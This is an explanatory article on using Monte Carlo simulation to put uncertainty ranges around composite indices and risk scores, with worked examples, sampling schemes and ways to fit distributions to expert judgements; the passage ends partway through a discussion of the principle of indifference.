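# Monte Carlo ranges for composite indices and their use in risk decisions under high uncertainty

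## What a composite index is and where its uncertainty comes from

A composite index is one number calculated from several indicators. Governments, international bodies and companies use these indices to compare things that no single measurement captures, such as how innovative a country is or how badly a storm could damage a stretch of coast. The people who build an index work with incomplete data and make many decisions that could have been different, so the scores, usually a figure out of 100 or a place in a ranking, are less exact than they look. Monte Carlo simulation shows how much the missing data and these decisions could change the result. A computer recalculates the index thousands of times, each time with different plausible inputs, and reports the range of results instead of a single figure.

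### How an index is built

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps, from defining the concept to presenting the results. Four of them produce the number: choosing indicators, filling gaps in the data, normalising, and weighting and aggregating (one step). The manual's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, published by the United Nations in 2001, which combines eight indicators: patents, royalties, internet diffusion, technology exports, telephones, electricity, years of schooling, and enrolment in science and engineering degrees.

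Choosing indicators involves compromise. An index builder who wants to know how many employees use computers may find data only on how many have access to one, and have to use that instead. If a country has missing figures, the builder can drop the country or estimate them from the available data, which is called imputation. Most imputation methods assume that whether a figure is missing does not depend on its value. That assumption fails if, say, rich households are less likely to report their income, and no statistical test can detect the failure.

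Normalisation puts indicators measured in different units on a common scale. Min-max normalisation places every value between 0 (the worst in the group) and 1 (the best):

normalised value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The z-score measures how far a value lies from the group's average, in units of the standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average):

normalised value = (value − average) / standard deviation

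The patent figures for five countries in the Technology Achievement Index are 187 for Finland, 271 for Sweden, 289 for the United States, 779 for South Korea and 994 for Japan. Min-max scaling gives the United States 0.13 and South Korea 0.73, while their z-scores are −0.67 and +0.86. If Japan leaves the group, South Korea's min-max value rises to 1 even though its patent figure is the same, so a single extreme value can change other countries' scores.

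Builders next choose the weights, the first step on which they openly disagree. They can derive weights from statistical patterns in the data, ask experts to distribute a budget of points, or poll the public, but most give every indicator the same weight. The OECD regards weights as "essentially value judgements" however they are chosen, and this includes equal weights. In an ordinary weighted average, the weights determine how much of a gain in one indicator makes up for a loss in another. Builders often mean something else when they call an indicator important. Indicators also tend to rise and fall together. *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical study of published indices, found that in most cases this correlation prevents developers from giving indicators the importance they state, whatever weights they choose.

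### Two averages, two orders

Aggregation is the rule that combines the normalised indicators. The usual one is the weighted arithmetic average:

score = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Here each I is a normalised indicator and each w its weight, and the weights add up to 1. According to da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, arithmetic averages remain the most common practice. A weighted geometric average multiplies where the arithmetic one adds:

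score = I₁^w₁ × I₂^w₂ × … × Iₙ^wₙ

The OECD compares arithmetic and geometric averages using two imaginary countries. Country A scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four equally weighted indicators, and country B scores 6 on all four. The arithmetic average is 6 for both, while the geometric average is 2.14 for A and 6 for B. If A's best score rises from 21 to 25, A leads by 7 to 6 on the arithmetic average but still trails B by 2.24 to 6 on the geometric average.

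The two rules differ in how far a strength can offset a weakness. The arithmetic average with equal weights lets a one-point gain on any indicator offset a one-point loss on any other. With the geometric average, the gain needed depends on the country's scores. At A's original scores, offsetting a small loss on an indicator at 1 takes a gain 21 times as large on the indicator at 21. The rule also changes what a government should do to climb the ranking. If A raises one of its weak indicators from 1 to 2, its geometric score rises by 19 per cent, whereas an extra point raises B's by only 4 per cent.

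The choice of average can change real rankings just as much. Among 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, with equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks 5th with the arithmetic mean and 16th with the geometric mean, while Belgium rises from 14th to 9th. South Korea had a very uneven profile, with the second-highest patent figure of the five countries above but an internet figure of 4.8 against Finland's 200.2. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran 17 methods on an invented set of ten countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, and the differences arose mainly for countries with unbalanced profiles and for methods that take their weights from the data. The choice of average may therefore hardly matter for a country with middling scores on every indicator.

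The steps also interact, so a builder cannot sensibly choose the normalisation and aggregation rules separately. For example, min-max normalisation gives the country that performs worst on an indicator a score of 0, which makes its geometric average 0 however well it does on the other indicators.

### Seven steps, three kinds of uncertainty

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed that builders examine such effects while constructing an index, and tried this on the Technology Achievement Index. They located uncertainty at seven steps, which also appear in the OECD handbook that all three helped write.

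| Step | What could have been different | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting indicators | The builder includes or leaves out an indicator | Choice of method, often with a value judgement behind it |
| Data quality | Measurement and sampling errors shift the figures | Poorly known quantity |
| Filling gaps | Another imputation method gives another figure | Poorly known quantity, estimated by a chosen method |
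| Normalisation | Min-max, z-scores or ranks | Choice of method |
| Weighting scheme | Expert budgets, other forms of consultation, or weights from the data | Choice of method, with a value judgement about whose view counts |
| Values of the weights | Two experts give health 0.2 and 0.4 | Value judgement |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic, geometric or another rule | Choice of method and value judgement |

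The right-hand column sorts the sources of uncertainty by what would resolve them. A poorly known quantity, such as a country's literacy rate, has a true value that a better survey would come closer to. No observation can prove a choice of method correct, though a builder can have good or bad reasons for preferring z-scores to min-max. Value judgements are even harder to settle, since people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much income to give up for clean air.

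Probabilities have a different meaning when they are attached to an analyst's choices rather than to measured quantities. If a report gives a 90 per cent chance that the literacy rate lies between 71 and 76 per cent, it is making a claim about the world, and a full census could show that the rate was 79. The weight for health is a choice, so no census could show that the right weight lies outside a range of 0.2 to 0.4. A computer can draw weights at random from that range, but the resulting percentages describe how the analyst set up the draw. The spread of scores or ranks produced by varying weights and methods is called a robustness range. It shows how far a result depends on the analyst's decisions, but it does not locate an unknown true value.

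Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar distinction within scientific models. Sometimes analysts know which variables matter and how they are related, but not the size of a key coefficient, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. At other times they are unsure which variables belong in the model at all. Morgan considers the first problem much easier. Bradley and Drechsler, writing on decision theory, argue that other kinds of uncertainty can be turned into uncertainty about facts only "at the cost of a large increase in its severity". For example, analysts could replace the question of which weights to use with the question of which weights the public would settle on after long discussion. Bradley and Drechsler's argument seems right in this case, because the new question has a factual answer but nobody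 has the data to estimate it. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values at stake.

Whether an index score has a true value depends on how the indicators relate to what the index measures. In a reflective index, they are interchangeable signs of one hidden quantity, much as the questions in a spelling test all reflect the same skill. In a formative index, the indicators define the thing measured, so removing one changes what the index is about. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues treat wellbeing as formative because its dimensions differ in kind and cannot replace one another. For an index like that, the only true score is the one that a fixed formula would give with error-free data, so changing the formula changes the true score.

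### Variability and ignorance

Uncertainty about facts comes from variability, which is real difference or chance in the world, and from ignorance, which is lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity. Specialists often call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A range that mixes them can lead to the wrong response.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Uncertainty and Variability*, uses body weight to explain the difference between ignorance and variability. An assessor who weighs everyone in a study will know the average weight better than one who guesses by eye, but people will still weigh different amounts. More or better data can reduce ignorance, but they can only describe variability more accurately, not reduce it. The National Research Council's *Waste Incineration and Public Health* (2000) gives examples from pollution. People near an incinerator breathe at different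 rates and eat different food, which is variability. An imprecise measurement of smokestack emissions is ignorance, as is doubt about which model links a dose of the pollutant to illness.

Suppose a flood index uses the highest river level of each year, which varies by chance. If the climate holds steady, the long-run frequency of levels above five metres is a single number, but thirty years of records may give a poor estimate of it. Ten more years of measurements would improve the estimate but would not make the river less variable. If a wide range comes mostly from lack of knowledge, better gauges or a new survey may be worth the money. If it comes mostly from natural variability, further study will not narrow it much, and the town needs higher walls or insurance.

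### The vocabulary of ranges

A probability distribution describes how likely each possible value of a quantity is. An analyst might give a district's vaccination rate a 20 per cent chance of being 70 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of being 75 and a 30 per cent chance of being 80. Most distributions used in practice cover a continuous scale, but the idea is the same.

A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of results falls. If 1,000 simulated index scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the 5th percentile is near the 50th score. If the 5th percentile is 41 and the 95th is 58, 90 per cent of the simulated scores lie between 41 and 58, and that interval is a probabilistic range.

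The 90 per cent stated with the range is its nominal level. An analyst who reports the 10th to the 90th percentile of the same scores gets a narrower range with a nominal level of 80 per cent. The analyst can report either figure without checking the range against reality.

Coverage is how often the ranges from a procedure contain the true value. If a health ministry publishes a 90 per cent range for the vaccination rate in each of 200 districts, and a complete count later finds the true rate inside the range in 130 of them, the coverage is 65 per cent. That is below the nominal level of 90 per cent, so the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place. Coverage requires a true value, so it does not apply to a robustness range obtained by varying an index's weights, however many times the index is recalculated.

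### Why a single score misleads, and why risk raises the stakes

A single score hides all of this, and a rank hides more because it turns differences of any size into whole places. In *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2020) compared the Global Health Security Index with the course of the Covid-19 pandemic, which offered a partial test of it. In October 2019 the index scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, using 140 questions. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Brazil, with 59.7, was two places above Singapore, with 58.7. In late February 2020 President Donald Trump cited the top rank as a sign that the United States was ready. By June the United States, the United Kingdom and Brazil were among the countries hit hardest, while Singapore had done better than its rank suggested.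 Only 20 of 178 countries had a rank in the pandemic figures within 20 places of their index rank.

Figures from the first months are a rough test of the index, because countries tested and counted differently and a government may fail to make good use of a capacity that an index measured correctly. Kaiser and colleagues also had little evidence that governments based their policies on the index. Their more general complaint is that each step from local data to a global score adds uncertainty and hides value judgements, so the decision maker sees neither. A range around the 83.5 would have shown part of what was hidden, but it would not have made up for what the index left out. Critics whom they cite pointed to political leadership and experience of earlier epidemics as omissions.

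The problem is more serious for risk indices, partly because of how they are calculated. Many combine hazard (how likely and how strong a damaging event is), exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how badly the event would harm them). Some multiply the three, which compounds any errors. If each component is 20 per cent too low, the product is about half of what it should be, and if each is 20 per cent too high, the product is 73 per cent too high. Officials may also use the result to decide which district gets a flood barrier, so a district could miss out because a bad estimate put it just below the threshold.

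Regulators have known about this problem for decades. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) quotes William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA, who in 1984 wanted risk calculations "expressed as distributions of estimates and not as magic numbers". The Council found that the agency had made little headway in the ten years since.

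## How random sampling turns uncertain inputs into a range

An analyst who wants to publish a distribution of scores, as Ruckelshaus asked, has to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the index. Monte Carlo simulation does this by recalculating the index thousands of times.

Measurement laboratories have a standard procedure for this, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology, and most users know the document as JCGM 101:2008, after the joint committee that wrote it. Its steps carry over to a composite index almost unchanged:

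1. Write down the formula and give every uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Choose the number of runs.
3. Draw one value at random from each input distribution.
4. Put these values into the formula and store the result. This is one run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the runs are complete.
6. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
7. Read off the percentiles at the ends of the range, such as the 5th and the 95th.

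Every input changes in every run. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the index-building software COINr, warns against changing one input at a time because uncertainties interact. For example, an error in one input may matter only when another input is high.

### A worked example

Suppose a district has a risk index from 0 to 100:

index = 0.5 × hazard + 0.3 × exposure + 0.2 × vulnerability

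The analysts are unsure of all three scores, so they give each one a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Hazard has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, exposure a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8, and vulnerability a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. They also treat the inputs as independent, so a high draw for hazard does not make a high draw for exposure any more likely. (Real inputs often do rise and fall together, which changes the range.)

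To draw a hazard score, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the matching percentile. If the number is 0.73, the draw is the 73rd percentile of the hazard distribution, which is 66.1. Five runs might look like this:

| Run | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1 | 37.1 | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| 2 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 52.0 | 88.6 | 69.1 |
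| 4 | 55.7 | 30.8 | 64.9 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 41.6 | 97.2 | 63.1 |

In run 2 a low hazard score and a high vulnerability score nearly cancel out. In run 3 all three scores are high, and the index comes close to 70, the level at which the officials in this example would act. All three scores are rarely high in the same run, and a simulation shows how often this happens.

After 10,000 runs, the average index is about 56 and the standard deviation is about 6.3. The 90 per cent range runs from the 500th result in the sorted list, about 45.6, to the 9,500th, about 66.4. About 130 runs end above the threshold of 70, so the exceedance probability, the chance that the index lies above the threshold, is about 1.3 per cent.

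The normal distribution does not fit this scale perfectly, because about 2 per cent of the vulnerability draws exceed 100, the scale's maximum. An analyst could avoid this by choosing a bounded distribution.

### A formula that gives the same answer

This example does not actually need a simulation. Scientists have long used a formula, called the delta method or error propagation, that combines the standard deviations directly:

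standard deviation of the result ≈ √[(s₁σ₁)² + (s₂σ₂)² + … + (sₙσₙ)²]

Each σ is the standard deviation of an input. Each s is a slope: the amount by which the result changes when that input rises by one unit and the others stay put. In a weighted sum the slopes are simply the weights, so the calculation is

√[(0.5 × 10)² + (0.3 × 8)² + (0.2 × 15)²] = √(25 + 5.76 + 9) = 6.3

The simulation's figures can be calculated more directly, because a weighted sum of independent normal inputs is also normal. In a normal distribution, 90 per cent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, which gives a range of 56 ± 10.4, or 45.6 to 66.4. The threshold of 70 is 2.22 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.3 per cent of values lie above that point.

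For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the formula gives the exact standard deviation whatever the shape of the input distributions. The range is less reliable because it also assumes that the result is roughly normal. OIML tests this by adding four inputs with rectangular distributions, in which all values between two limits are equally likely. One input is ten times as uncertain as the others. The formula gives a 95 per cent range of −19.9 to 19.9, whereas the simulation gives −17.0 to 17.0. The formula's range is wider, even though its standard deviation is correct, because the dominant input has hard limits and the total takes on its flat shape instead of the long tails of a bell curve.

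### Where the formula fails

The delta method replaces the real formula with a straight-line approximation around the best estimates of the inputs. This works as long as the formula is nearly straight over the range in which the inputs vary.

The delta method is only approximate for a product, because a product is not linear in its inputs. Suppose the district's analysts multiply the three scores and divide by 10,000, which gives 16.8 at the mean values. The delta method puts the standard deviation at 5.7 and the 90 per cent range at 7.5 to 26.1. The correct range is about 8.5 to 27, because three high scores multiply into a very high result, while three low ones cannot push the product below zero. The error is proportionally larger in the upper tail, where the delta method gives a 1 per cent chance that the product is above 30 and the true chance is more than twice that.

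The United Nations climate panel (IPCC 2006) advises countries on calculating the uncertainty in their greenhouse gas inventories, which are largely sums of products. It considers the formula reasonably accurate for products when the standard deviation is below about 0.3 of the mean. In the example above, the ratio is 0.34. At higher ratios, the formula tends to understate the uncertainty of products and ratios, and it gives a symmetric range even when the true range is skewed. For example, a range from 65 per cent below the mean to 126 per cent above it may come out as plus or minus 100 per cent. IPCC recommends Monte Carlo simulation for large uncertainties, skewed distributions and complicated formulas. Countries still learn both methods from training material such as UNFCCC's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025).

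Ratios can be worse, because they become very large when the denominator is near zero. Suppose an index divides the hazard score by a coping capacity score with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The ratio at the means is 1.2, and the delta method gives a 90 per cent range of 0.52 to 1.88. The correct range is 0.72 to 2.46. An official who relied on the delta method would think a ratio of 2.4 was almost impossible.

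Sometimes the formula leaves out a source of uncertainty altogether. In one OIML example, a laboratory compares a weight with a reference weight and corrects for the buoyancy of the air. The correction is the product of two differences, each with a best estimate of zero. The slopes there are also zero, so the formula treats the correction as if it were certain. It gives a standard deviation of 0.054 milligrams, while the simulation gives 0.075. Adding terms for the curvature makes the formula agree with the simulation but requires more algebra.

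The same thing happens with thresholds. If officials label every district above 70 "red", a small change in hazard around its mean of 60 does not change the example district's label. All the slopes are zero, so the delta method gives an uncertainty of zero for the label, but the district turns red in 1.3 per cent of simulation runs.

Ranks depend on thresholds, because a district moves up a place when its score passes that of the district above it. A second district might have an index with a mean of 54 and the same standard deviation of 6.3, with inputs independent of the first district's. It would rank below the first district on mean score but score higher in about 41 per cent of runs. An analyst could work this out by hand for two districts, but for fifty it is much easier to rank all of them in every run and count how often each one lands in each place.

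An analyst can't always tell in advance whether a formula is close enough to a straight line for the delta method. In doubtful cases, OIML recommends using both the delta method and random sampling, then comparing the ends of the two ranges. If the ends agree to the number of digits that matter, the analyst can use the delta method for similar problems in future.

### Sampling error

Two analysts who simulate the same index with different random numbers will get slightly different ranges. This sampling error comes from the limited number of runs. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a simulated figure and the figure that an unlimited number of runs would give. For the mean of N runs it is

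standard error of the mean = standard deviation / √N

With 10,000 runs of the risk index, this is 6.3 / 100, or about 0.06. The ends of the range are less stable than the mean, because few runs land near them. For a percentile, the formula is

standard error of a percentile = √[p(1 − p) / N] / f

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction and f is the height of the distribution curve at that percentile. At the 5th percentile of the risk index, f is 0.0164 and the standard error is about 0.13, twice that of the mean.

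| Runs | Standard error of the mean | Standard error of the 5th percentile | Standard error of the chance of exceeding 70 | Width of the true 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.1 percentage points | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 percentage points | 20.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.011 percentage points | 20.7 |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an analyst needs 100 times as many runs for one more correct digit. Using few runs affects estimates of rare outcomes most. With only 100 runs, about one simulation in four would contain no score above 70, and a careless analyst might report that the district could not reach the threshold.

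The last column of the table does not change. A million runs locate the ends of the range very precisely but do not narrow it, because the analysts know no more about the district than they did at the start. Better data would narrow the range. If a new survey halved the standard deviation of the hazard score from 10 to 5, the 90 per cent range would shrink to between 48.5 and 63.5. A large number of simulations is therefore not a sign of reliability. The COINr manual also points out, in *Sensitivity analysis*, that the estimated uncertainty of an index is only a lower bound, since nobody can vary everything that might be wrong with the index.

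### How many runs are enough

For a range with nominal level p, OIML advises at least 10,000 / (1 − p) runs, which is 100,000 for a 90 per cent range and 200,000 for a 95 per cent range. Higher levels need more runs because their end points lie further out in the tails. A million runs will often give the width of a 95 per cent range correctly to one or two significant digits, but OIML does not guarantee that any fixed number will be enough.

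These figures are cautious for an index reported in whole numbers. With 10,000 runs, the lower end of the risk index range would typically be wrong by about 0.1, which rarely matters if the range is reported as "46 to 66" but does matter if the lower end is reported as 45.6. In an example the IPCC describes, analysts in the United States used 50,000 runs to estimate how much carbon the country's farm soils had gained, because they reported results to one decimal place and the results were fairly stable at that level.

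OIML also offers a procedure for deciding when to stop. The computer works in batches, of 10,000 runs each for a 90 per cent range, and calculates the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the range for every batch. It averages each figure across the batches and uses the differences between batches to estimate the standard error of that average. It stops when twice the standard error of every average is within a tolerance that depends on how many digits the analyst wants. If the analyst wants the standard deviation of the risk index to two digits (6.3), the tolerance is 0.05. The mean would typically meet it after about 70,000 runs, but the ends of the range would need nearly 300,000.

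The stopping rule can end the simulation too soon, because the first two or three batches may agree by chance. Burger, Nikolić and Panić (2022) tried the procedure on a model of two pressure balances and found that it stopped too early in a large number of cases. An analyst can guard against this by setting a minimum of, say, 100,000 runs before the rule applies.

For most indices, the number of runs is not a practical problem. In 2008, OIML timed a million runs of a formula with five inputs at a few seconds on an ordinary computer. Analysts should record the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, so that anyone with the same software can reproduce the result exactly.

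### Spreading the draws more evenly

Random draws cluster and leave gaps. A small simulation might by chance draw too many high hazard values, which pulls the whole range upwards. Two sampling schemes reduce this problem by spreading the draws more evenly.

Latin hypercube sampling cuts each input distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are runs, and draws once from each slice. With four runs, the hazard slices are below 53.3, 53.3 to 60, 60 to 66.7, and above 66.7. The computer does the same for exposure and vulnerability, then shuffles each input's draws before combining them into runs. The draws for each input now cover its full distribution, but the combinations may still cluster. For example, the highest hazard draw could be paired with the highest exposure draw, and the lowest with the lowest.

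Quasi-random sampling also covers combinations of inputs evenly. Instead of ordinary random draws, it uses a fixed mathematical sequence, such as the Sobol' sequence, to spread points across the space of all inputs. Suppose an analyst plots exposure against hazard, both in percentiles, and divides the square into a four-by-four grid. A suitable block of 16 Sobol' points puts exactly one point in each cell, while a Latin hypercube of 16 points may leave some cells empty and put several points in others.

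The better sampling scheme depends on the formula. Latin hypercube sampling removes the part of the error in the mean that comes from each input acting alone (*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, 2022). The inputs don't interact in a weighted sum like the risk index, so the gain is very large. In tests for *LAT* (2026), a comparison of sampling designs, the error for a function of this kind shrank almost in proportion to N^(−3/2), where N is the number of runs. At that rate, 100 times as many runs cut the error by a factor of about 1,000, compared with 10 for plain random sampling. With five inputs, one quasi-random method was worse than the Latin hypercube by a factor of 210, but quasi-random points did far better for smooth products.

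Most users of a range care more about its ends than about the mean. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) also tested how well each scheme estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles, using the sum of five squared normal variables, whose true percentiles are 1.146 and 11.071. Latin hypercube sampling was only marginally better than plain random sampling, while the Sobol' sequence was clearly better than both. This makes sense because a percentile depends on whether the whole combination of inputs falls above or below a certain level, so spreading out each input separately helps only partly, even when the index is a simple sum.

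Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that quasi-random sampling is the safest choice when the analyst does not know what kind of function the model is. They found that Latin hypercubes clearly beat plain sampling only when all the inputs matter about equally and interact little, and they think such models are uncommon. Such models may be uncommon in engineering, but many composite indices fit the description, since most builders give their indicators equal weights and add them up. Even so, I expect the result on percentiles to matter more here than the result on means.

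 For a range, the Sobol' sequence is still the better choice.

Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's distribution into as many slices as there are runs, so an analyst who decides that 1,000 runs were too few cannot simply add one more and has to draw the whole set again. With plain or quasi-random sampling, the analyst can keep adding runs until the results settle.

The choice of sampling scheme matters when one of the inputs comes from a slow model, such as a flood simulation that takes an hour per run, but it matters little for an index that a computer can recalculate a million times in seconds. If even a good sampling scheme would take too long, OIML suggests doing 50 or 100 runs, calculating their mean and standard deviation, and assuming that the result is normally distributed. This still accounts for curvature in the formula, but the tails of the range come from the assumed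 distribution rather than from the runs.

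## Choosing distributions for measured and expert-judged inputs

In the district example, hazard had a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulation does not show whether those figures are sensible. Analysts have to get them from data or, where data are lacking, from experts.

Both approaches need an input that has a true value, such as a vaccination rate or the average damage from a flood. Weights have none, so drawing them at random needs a different justification.

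### Sampling error

If 300 of 400 randomly chosen children in a district have had a vaccine, the best estimate of the vaccination rate is 75 per cent. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The analyst can draw the rate from a normal distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 2.2, which has a 90 per cent range of 71.4 to 78.6.

That calculation assumes the survey team picked each child independently. Teams often visit a few villages and check many children in each, because travel is expensive. Children from one village tend to be alike, so each extra child there adds less information. With 20 children from each of 20 villages, and a correlation of 0.1 between children from the same village, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, a factor known as the design effect. The 400 children provide as much information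 as 138 picked independently, and the range widens to between 69 and 81.

When an index uses an average, the standard deviation of the input distribution should be the standard error of that average, but analysts sometimes use the standard deviation of individuals instead. If household incomes in a district have a standard deviation of 12,000 euros, a random survey of 400 households estimates the average income with a standard error of only 600 euros. Drawing the average from a distribution with a standard deviation of 12,000 euros would treat real differences between households as uncertainty about the average, and make the input 20 times too uncertain.

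The standard error also leaves out errors that affect the whole survey. If parents tend to say that their children are vaccinated when they are not, a larger sample will not reduce this bias. The analyst has to judge the size of the bias and give it its own distribution.

### The bootstrap

Formulas based on the normal distribution work badly for small, lopsided samples. Suppose ten recorded floods in a district caused damage of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 14 and 60 million euros, an average of 10 million. The usual small-sample formula gives a 90 per cent range of −0.4 to 20.4 million for the long-run average, although damage cannot be negative.

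The bootstrap gets a range directly from the data. The computer draws ten floods at random from the list, allowing repeats, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the averages form the input distribution. For these ten floods, the 90 per cent range is about 3 to 21 million. It is lopsided, as it should be, and contains no negative values.

About 35 per cent of the bootstrap resamples leave out the 60 million flood, and none can include a worse one because the bootstrap draws only from the records. An analyst who thinks a worse flood is possible has to add it by judgement.

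Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests a way to choose distributions for technologies with almost no track record. A company that plans to use AI-driven robots in its warehouse could borrow the distribution of picking times from older robots. To allow for rare but extreme failures, the simulation would draw from a second distribution with a long upper tail in a small share ε of runs. The company can refit both distributions as its own data come in. Until then, ε is a guess, even though it largely determines how often the simulation produces a disaster.

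### Missing values as distributions

An imputed figure is an estimate, so the analyst should not enter it as a measured value. Multiple imputation uses a statistical model to estimate the missing figure from the available data, then adds a random error of realistic size. Repeating this gives a set of plausible values whose spread shows how uncertain the figure is.

In *Sensitivity Analysis of the e-Business Readiness Composite Indicator*, Tarantola, Nardo and colleagues filled 22 gaps in the 2002 data for a European Commission index of how well companies in each country used the internet. They filled each gap 50 times, fitted a normal distribution to the 50 values, and drew from that distribution in the simulation. Many analysts would have kept only the average of the 50 values.

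Some of these distributions were implausible. For Denmark, the imputed share of companies selling through specialised online marketplaces had a mean of 1 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 points. About 45 per cent of draws from that distribution are negative, and many others are far above 3 per cent, the highest figure in any country with data. This did little harm, because the indicator accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variance in Denmark's score. Germany's missing broadband figure mattered much more, accounting for 38 per cent of the variance in Germany's score. Its distribution had a mean of 32 per cent and a standard deviation of 31 points, so the imputation had hardly narrowed down the value.

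An analyst can avoid impossible values by using a bounded distribution or by imputing on a scale that keeps values within the limits. If countries with poor results tend not to report them, all 50 imputations will be too favourable, and neither method corrects this.

### Fitting a distribution to three numbers

Experts often give a three-point estimate (a low value, a best guess and a high value). The best guess might be the mean, median or mode. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against asking for a best guess alone, partly because of this ambiguity. The low and high values are ambiguous too, since some experts mean absolute limits and others mean a range that the true value could well fall outside.

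In the table below, a and b are absolute limits, m is the mode, and L and U are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Distribution | What it assumes | When it is defensible | How to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All values between two hard limits are equally likely | Rounding errors, or a narrow range with real limits | Use a and b, or extend L and U outwards by (U − L)/18 each |
| Triangular | Hard limits and one peak, with a straight slope on each side | A rough judgement about a quantity with real limits | Use a, m and b |
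| PERT | Hard limits and a smooth curve with more probability near the peak | The expert has good reasons for the best guess | Use a, m and b, with mean (a + 4m + b)/6 |
| Normal | Symmetry and no hard limits | Many small errors that add up, far from any limit | Mean (L + U)/2, standard deviation (U − L)/3.29 |
| Lognormal | Only positive values, with a long upper tail | A positive quantity that experts know to within a factor | Median √(L × U), standard deviation of the logarithm ln(U/L)/3.29 |

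Suppose an expert says that a flooded district would need at least 10 days to restore clean water, most likely 20 and at most 60. Three of these distributions fit that statement.

| Distribution | Mean | 90 per cent range | Chance of more than 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 35 days | 12.5 to 57.5 | 20 per cent |
| Triangular | 30 days | 15 to 50 | 5 per cent |
| PERT | 25 days | 13 to 41 | 0.4 per cent |

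The uniform distribution does not use the best guess. The PERT distribution gives the best guess four times the weight of either limit in the mean. This weight is a convention, but it helps to make a delay of more than 50 days look almost impossible. An analyst who uses PERT should ask the expert whether they agree that such a delay is that unlikely.

If the expert meant 10 and 60 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the distribution has to extend beyond them. A triangular distribution with its peak at 20 would run from about 2 to 74 days. A computer can find such limits by trial and error, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) do in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* when they fit PERT distributions to experts' ranges.

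When an expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of an input, the median helps an analyst choose between a normal and a lognormal distribution. A normal distribution has its median halfway between the other two percentiles, which is 35 for a range of 10 to 60. A lognormal has its median at their geometric mean, √(10 × 60), or about 24. If the expert's median is 20, the lognormal fits better, though not exactly.

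### One range, three distributions

The choice of distribution matters more when the range is wide. Suppose an expert gives only a 90 per cent range of €1 million to €100 million for the damage from a cyberattack. An analyst could fit a lognormal, uniform or log-uniform distribution. A log-uniform distribution makes the logarithm of the damage uniform, so damage of €1 million to €10 million is as likely as damage of €10 million to €100 million.

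| | Lognormal | Log-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | Just above 0 | 0.8 | −4.5 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Mean | 27 | 25 | 50.5 |
| 99th percentile | 260 | 123 | 104 |
| Chance of exceeding 50 | 12.5 per cent | 18.5 per cent | 50.5 per cent |
| Chance of exceeding 150 | 2.7 per cent | 0 | 0 |

All three distributions put 5 per cent of their probability below 1 and 5 per cent above 100, so an analyst cannot choose between them from the expert's statement alone. The uniform distribution gives a 4 per cent chance of negative damage. The analyst could cut it off at zero, but its mean would still be about twice that of the others.

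The lognormal and log-uniform distributions have nearly the same mean and would give similar results for an index that mostly concerns typical damage, but they differ greatly on rare events. An insurer that fails if damage exceeds 150 million has a 2.7 per cent chance of failing under the lognormal and none under the log-uniform. The expert never mentioned 150 million, so this difference comes from the choice of distribution.

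The analyst can narrow the choice by asking the expert for more percentiles. A median of 10 would rule out the uniform distribution, and the 25th and 75th percentiles would help distinguish the lognormal (3.9 and 26) from the log-uniform (2.8 and 36). The analyst should also ask about the tail directly, for example whether damage above 150 million is possible and what would have to happen. If the expert can't say, the analyst can run the simulation with each distribution and see whether the decision changes.

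### The argument for a uniform distribution

Many analysts use a uniform distribution when they know only the limits of a quantity, because it seems to assume the least. The argument, which philosophers call the principle of indifference, runs as follows:

1. The analyst knows only that the quantity lies between two limits.
2. This knowledge gives no reason to favour one part of the range over another part of the same width.
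3. People should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them.
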